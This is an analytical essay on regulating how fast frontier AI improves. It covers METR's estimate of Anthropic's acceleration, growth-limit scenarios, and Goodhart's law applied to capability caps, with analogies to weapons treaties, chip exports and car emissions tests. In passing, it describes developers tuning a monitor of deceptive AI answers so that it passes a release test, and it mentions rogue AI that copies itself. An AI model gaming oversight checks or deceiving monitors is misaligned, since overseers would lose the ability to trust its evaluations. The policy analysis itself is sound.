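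But Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much faster the company is going. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 per cent of the original time, so the company would be going about 1.35 times as fast. The increase could be much larger if Claude also helped people with the rest, or close to zero if one slow step held everything up. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems, but this doesn't show how much the code improved its models either.

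A more relevant test in Anthropic's safety policy is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The company makes this judgement itself too. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and saying that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read that version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

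METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the question. It used the company's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate before that. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the results were:

| How METR estimated the pace | Pace compared with earlier progress |
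|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These figures include unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, did not include the newest ones. A legal limit that counted only released models would therefore miss some of the acceleration. Infobae also mentions METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If progress was unusually slow then, a limit defined as a multiple of that pace would be too strict.

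AI's share of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR guessed that it was about 80 per cent. By that guess, if Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is short of a doubling. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total would have to be about 2.25 times, which is well within METR's range. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold already, in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

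METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so nobody outside can settle this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions because publishing what drove the acceleration would help others go faster. That worry seems reasonable, but the same secrecy would make a speed limit very hard to enforce in public. A company could also dispute almost any finding. For example, if the law allowed 1.5 times the old pace, the choice of method alone could put Anthropic comfortably inside the limit or at nearly twice the limit.

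### Three years under a growth limit

Suppose these problems had solutions, and governments used Epoch AI's index, on which GPT-6 Astra has 167 points. They could forbid any model above 167, or they could let the best score rise by 14 points a year, its recent pace. Suppose also that without a limit the industry would progress at twice that rate, as METR thinks Anthropic is doing. The highest scores would be:

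| Years from the start | Fixed cap | Limit of 14 points a year | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| 1 | 167 | 181 | 195 |
| 2 | 167 | 195 | 223 |
| 3 | 167 | 209 | 251 |

After three years, the best model under the growth limit would be 42 points above the fixed cap, about the same as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out three and a half years apart. Without a limit, the industry would reach the same level, 209 points, in a year and a half, so the growth limit would delay it by a year and a half. The limit would not prevent any ability from being developed, and whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on what researchers learned in the meantime.

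The growth limit would work better than the fixed cap if the original level were too strict, because it relaxes without a new negotiation. It would work worse if safety research stalled, because the permitted level would keep rising. Amodei's fifth element would help in that case by blocking models when safety had not kept up.

A government would also have to decide whose growth to limit. If the limit applied to each company's models, a developer at 150 points would need more than a year to reach the level Astra has already reached, and the law would preserve the leaders' advantage. If it applied only to the highest score in the industry, the first company to move could use up the year's allowance, which would give companies a reason to rush at the start of each year.

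### Objections from both sides

President Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". If the winner gains a permanent advantage, even a short delay could be very harmful. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that the law would bind only American companies and that one Chinese model was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If three successive models were each delayed by the full 90 days, the total delay would be nine months, which could use up most or all of that lead.

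Amodei would tighten export controls to slow China down, and he rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a response from the Chinese state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to coordination rather than to caution. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he thinks AI companies should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or forming a cartel. ETV Bharat reported in September that he also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A cartel is a fair worry when the companies that would agree to slow down already lead the field. But a company that delays alone bears the disadvantage alone, as OpenAI says it did in September.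 Amodei answers that nobody should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, in effect argued in Freedom Bunker that the regulator would be the weak point, because Amodei says little about how to control the officials who could stop a model. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, argued that if Amodei really believes AI could end humanity, he shouldn't be running Anthropic. Häggström partly agrees with Sacks and thinks a company in that position should stop whether or not its rivals do.

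### What the White House accord binds

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mint, it sets out four layers of oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei sees it as support for embedded evaluators across the industry.

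A company that ignored the accord would risk criticism but no penalty. The reported terms cover how companies supervise themselves and don't include a maximum rate of progress or a waiting period. No Chinese developer signed the accord. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go further by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But Business Standard notes that these laws don't limit how quickly models can improve themselves either.

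## How limits become design targets, and what has been tried against it

When governments have put limits on weapons and chips into force, builders have usually designed up to them. There is less evidence about other AI limits, because most are proposals or rules that companies set for themselves.

| Case | What it limits | Who measures it, and how | How the number changes | Do builders design to it? |
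|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-inch guns, 1936 | Calibre | Each government reports its own guns | Returned to 16 inches when Japan refused | Britain did, before the limit applied |
| Missiles (SALT I, Iraq) | Silo dimensions; range | Satellites; UN inspectors | A later treaty; orders from inspectors | Yes, and around it |
| Nuclear tests | Explosive yield | Foreign seismologists, later also teams on site | Never changed | The largest tests came close to it |
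| Chip exports | Processing speed, later also density | Anyone can calculate it from the design | The US government issues a new rule | Yes, and around it |
| Company safety policies | Effective compute | The company estimates it | The company decides; three have dropped it | No evidence |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training compute and research | Inspectors count chips and read code | A technical body, subject to two vetoes | Untried |
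| Test results | Scores on benchmarks | Developers or outside testers | New tests or new editions of an index | Untried as a cap, but test questions leak into training |
| OpenAI's proposal | Error in predicting text | Each developer, on private text | Undecided | Untried |
| Speed of progress | Waiting time, or rise in capability | The company, perhaps with outside evaluators | An agency could lengthen the wait | Untried as a law |

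In most of the AI cases the builder also does the measuring. Of the weapon limits, that was true only of the naval guns.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply the idea to almost any measure used as a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from the goal behind it, and note that they often occur together. In their simple model, a regulator accepts whatever scores above a threshold. Under a limit, the regulator accepts whatever scores below the threshold, so the concern is a system that scores low but can do a great deal.

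Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error and occurs even when nobody cheats. It would affect a cap on a capability score such as Epoch AI's index. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model that all score exactly 150, the cap, and that their real ability varies around that score with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the real ability of the best version will be nearly 8 points above its score. If the developer can identify that version with its own tests, it will naturally release it. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

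The harm from the error depends on how large the error can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines a case where a measure equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is very weak. But if extreme errors are common enough, the highest-scoring items tend to be worse than those just below them. Leaked test questions could cause such errors, because a model that has memorised the answers may score far above its real ability. A cap would then ban that model and allow a stronger one that had never seen the questions.

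Extremal Goodhart happens when a measure moves outside the range in which people observed its connection to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they can handle. OpenAI's proposal has a similar problem. The company knows which abilities appeared as its models' prediction error fell to current levels, but near the unknown floor an equally small improvement might bring far more ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

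Causal Goodhart results from the regulator's own action. If someone uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds enough of them, the windmills slow the wind and the model becomes inaccurate. A cap on training compute might have a comparable effect. Compute and ability have risen together partly because the same companies had the money and researchers to increase compute and improve methods. A cap would restrict compute but not money or researchers, so companies would put more of both into efficiency. Models at the cap would then be better than past models trained with the same compute. MIRI's draft treaty restricts efficiency research partly to prevent this.

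In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose aims differ from the regulator's exploits the measure. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the regulator offers an incentive and the other party changes a factor the regulator had ignored or assumed would stay constant. Nvidia did this when it designed the H20, changing the memory, which the American limits of 2023 did not cover.

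### Building up to a limit and building around it

Some builders go right up to a limit and stop there. Others stay within the limit but still gain what the rule was meant to prevent. People call both "designing to the limit", but only the second defeats the rule.

Nuclear tests close to the 150-kiloton limit weren't much of a problem, because the two governments had chosen it as a yield that either could use. The 10,000-ton limit on cruisers was more of a problem. Even Britain ended up building to it, so it may well have made the typical cruiser bigger. Building up to a limit therefore does harm when the people who set it expected most builders to stay well below it. If every AI developer trained a model to an agreed perplexity and stopped there, the agreement would have worked.

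Nvidia's H800 is a clear example of building around a limit, since it kept more than three times the permitted processing speed. So are the Soviet SS-19 and Iraq's G-1, which met the range limit only on paper. A useful test is whether the people who wrote the rule would have accepted the product if they had seen it beforehand. The negotiators of the naval treaties would have had little reason to object to the American battleships whose designers shortened the hull to fit better armour into 35,000 tons. BIS would clearly have objected to the H800, since it closed that gap a year later. The H20 is harder to judge because it was poor for training, the main concern, but good for inference.

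### The emissions gap in European cars

Measuring how much builders gain this way is hard because it requires knowing both the official number and the real one. European car emissions are a rare case in which researchers have tracked both for two decades.

Since 2009 the European Union has set each carmaker a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars. The target applies to emissions measured in a laboratory test, not on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares the laboratory figure with fuel use that drivers report on a German website. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, found that real emissions exceeded the official figure by 4 per cent for cars from 2001 and by about 37 per cent for cars from 2016.

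A constant gap wouldn't have mattered much, because a 10 per cent cut in the laboratory would still have meant a 10 per cent cut on the road. As the gap widened, most of the official improvement failed to appear on the road:

| Cars | Period | Fall in official emissions | Fall in real emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars in Germany, old test | 2009–2019 | 11.4% | 2.0% |
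| The same types, newer test | 2018–2022 | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| All cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids | 2018–2023 | 16% | 1% |

The first two rows come from *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024), an earlier report in the same series. The third comes from Díaz and colleagues.

The newer test, which the EU phased in from 2017, was meant to resemble real driving more closely. Among cars from 2018, the gap was 32.7 per cent under the old test and 7.7 per cent under the new one. These cars used the same roads, so the old test itself must have accounted for most of the earlier gap. The gap under the new test then began to grow, reaching 14.1 per cent for cars from 2022, according to Dornoff and colleagues.

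That last figure probably overstates the growth. It came from only about 2,700 cars, and Díaz and colleagues, using the same website, later put the gap at about 11 to 12 per cent for cars from 2021 to 2023. They also used data from about 8 million cars with fuel meters, which the EU has required in new cars since 2021. The meters showed a larger gap, but it grew only from 18 to 19 per cent over those years. Drivers who log their fuel may drive more economically, which would explain why the website gives lower figures. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports the European Commission's estimates of the gap for 2021 cars as 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel.

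Plug-in hybrids did much worse, with metered emissions 265 per cent above the official figure in 2021 and 401 per cent above it in 2023. This is mainly because the official calculation assumes that drivers use the battery for a much larger share of their driving than they do. The declared range of Iraq's G-1 missile depended on a similar assumption, that the army would fill the tanks only part of the way. In both cases the result could be accurate for the stated conditions and still be a poor guide to normal use.

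### How well the remedies have worked

Building up to a limit is harmless if the limit is set with a margin below the danger level, but that requires knowing where the danger begins. Anthropic wanted a sixfold margin of effective compute but could not establish it and later dropped it. Under a fixed cap on ordinary compute, a margin also shrinks as training methods improve. A sixfold margin lasts about 20 months if methods improve threefold a year, and one year if they improve sixfold. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests needed little margin, because a country would have gained almost nothing from a test slightly above it.

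Limiting several parameters at once has a better record, but the result depends on how the rule combines them. Nvidia could escape the American chip rule of 2022 by keeping a chip below either of its two thresholds. Under the 1936 treaty, however, a battleship had to meet every limit. UNSCOM similarly added a limit on the diameter of Iraqi missiles to the one on their range. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that rules with several measures behave much like rules with one. Builders look for whatever the list leaves out, as Nvidia did, so a longer list makes evasion harder but doesn't end it.

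Fixed test conditions prevent arguments such as the one over the G-1's fuel. The MTCR defines range with full tanks and no wind, which leaves an exporter much less room to argue. But fixed conditions also let builders know exactly what to optimise for, and the experience with cars shows that a more realistic test can lose accuracy too. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quotes ICCT researcher Uwe Tietge, who credits independent road tests in the United States for the much slower growth there in the gap between test and road results.

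Dornoff and colleagues propose using the fuel meters to correct the official figures. Suppose a company's cars emit 12 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in the starting years, and later 18 per cent more. An official average of 80 grams per kilometre then means 94.4 on the road. Regulators would divide 94.4 by 1.12, the original gap, and judge the company as if its official average were 84.3. In the proposal's example, the company must also make up for excess emissions from earlier cars, which raises the figure to 87.7. The company would then gain very little by gaming the test. Nobody has anything like a fuel meter for the abilities of an AI model, though evaluators inside companies could compare test scores with what people manage to do with the models.

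Undisclosed tests stop builders from preparing for particular questions. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses secrecy along with choosing tests at random, using a variety of measures, and deciding on a measure only after people have acted. Choosing at random would suit AI quite well. If inspectors drew questions from a very large pool, a developer who trained on the whole pool would mostly be teaching the model the subject. The European Commission already does something close to deciding on a measure afterward, since it can put a model under the stricter duties by weighing criteria for which the law gives no formula. That works when the decision only triggers extra duties, but under a hard cap, a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model without knowing whether it was legal.

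Secrecy also makes a finding harder to defend. The finding on the Al Samoud 2 was credible without a published calculation because experts from countries on both sides of the argument had agreed on it. A panel drawn from rival developers and rival governments might be the best way to run a secret test of AI models.

A limit on inputs catches some of what a test misses, and it doesn't depend on honest testing. A cap on post-training compute, added to a perplexity limit, would restrict large amounts of reinforcement learning, which a perplexity test doesn't detect. It would hardly affect fine-tuning, which needs very little compute. MIRI's draft treaty includes such a cap. Like any compute limit, it would become looser as methods improved, so it is better as a backstop than as the main rule.

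The remaining option is to revise the limits. BIS took about a year to close the gap that Nvidia had found within a month. The EU corrected its formula for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027, but newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections. Scheduling a review therefore doesn't guarantee that politicians will act on it. Revision can also be too slow, because reasonably complete fuel data take three years to arrive and an AI company can replace its best model several times in one year. It would help if the limit tightened automatically unless the parties agreed to stop it, so that delay or disagreement would leave the stricter number in place.

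### When to release a limit

Under the 1936 proviso, a refusal alone released the 14-inch limit, whereas it took an oversized ship to trigger Article 25 of the same treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examines which event should be the trigger in an AI agreement. Finke assumes a cap on training compute that NATO members and China have signed, and distinguishes conditions that relax the limit from those that end the agreement.

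He judges each condition by accuracy (whether it shows that the danger has really fallen), verifiability, how much control it leaves to each government, and precedent. He considers accuracy the most important, followed by control, verifiability and precedent. His grades are:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Control left to governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
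| None at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

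Finke doesn't discuss the 1936 treaty, but its proviso does badly on his most important criterion. Japan's refusal gave little indication of whether a larger gun was on its way, and a country hostile to the limit could trigger the proviso by doing nothing. The proviso was easy to verify, though, because a government either accepted the limit by the deadline or didn't. It also left every government free, including Japan.

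OpenAI's milestone, better monitoring of AI, is the opposite kind. Finke would class it as progress in preparedness, the only condition he grades high for accuracy. But OpenAI hasn't defined the milestone, so for now it would be hard to verify. Better monitoring would also address only some of Finke's concerns, since he wants the conditions to cover catastrophic misuse and serious damage to society as well as rogue AI. Until companies share safety standards, Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

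A release condition can become a design target too. Finke points out that companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy it whether or not doing so achieved its purpose. If the condition were a monitor that catches 99 per cent of deceptive answers on some test, developers would have a strong incentive to build a monitor for that test. Others could manipulate a condition to keep the limit in place. If the limit could be lifted only in the absence of incidents, for instance, a group that opposed AI could cause some.

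He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions. If governments can't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long, so signatories could stay ahead of an outsider that began to build one.

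The proposal handles uncertainty sensibly, since it doesn't require anyone to define safety at the start. But if an extension needs every government's consent, a government that wants the limit to end can simply disagree until it expires, much as Japan did. Finke suggests that the next phase could require agreement from only some of the signatories, which would reduce this danger. Five years is also a long time to keep a compute cap fixed. If efficiency tripled each year, methods would be 243 times as efficient by the end.

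Finke thinks a limit might need no release condition if it directly restricted a dangerous ability, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help. He accepts that nobody has yet defined such abilities in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion.

### Where AI differs from guns and missiles

An AI model can improve after inspectors have left, because its developer can give it new tools, better prompts or more computing time per answer without changing its weights. By contrast, Britain couldn't change its battleships' guns without a long delay, and Iraq would have had to rebuild the Al Samoud 2 to get much more range out of it. An inspection result for AI is out of date as soon as somebody finds a better way to use the model. MIRI's draft would have officials look for new ways of prompting old models, but once a developer has published the weights, there may be nobody they can order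 to stop.

The quantity also has no agreed unit. Two AI testers can both measure correctly and still disagree because they split text into different tokens or treat cheating differently, and more careful measurement wouldn't settle which choice is right. Seismologists argued for years about how many kilotons a Soviet test had produced, but they agreed on what a kiloton was, and a calibration explosion could settle much of the argument.

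Finally, nobody knows what level of AI capability is dangerous. The Security Council could look at a map and see what lay within 150 km of Iraq's border, but governments have no similar way to see what harm a model could do at a log-perplexity of 0.70 or a score of 86 per cent on an exam. In an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki writes that as AI surpasses people in more and more respects, it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable it is. Whatever number governments chose first, they would probably have to change it soon after models reached it.
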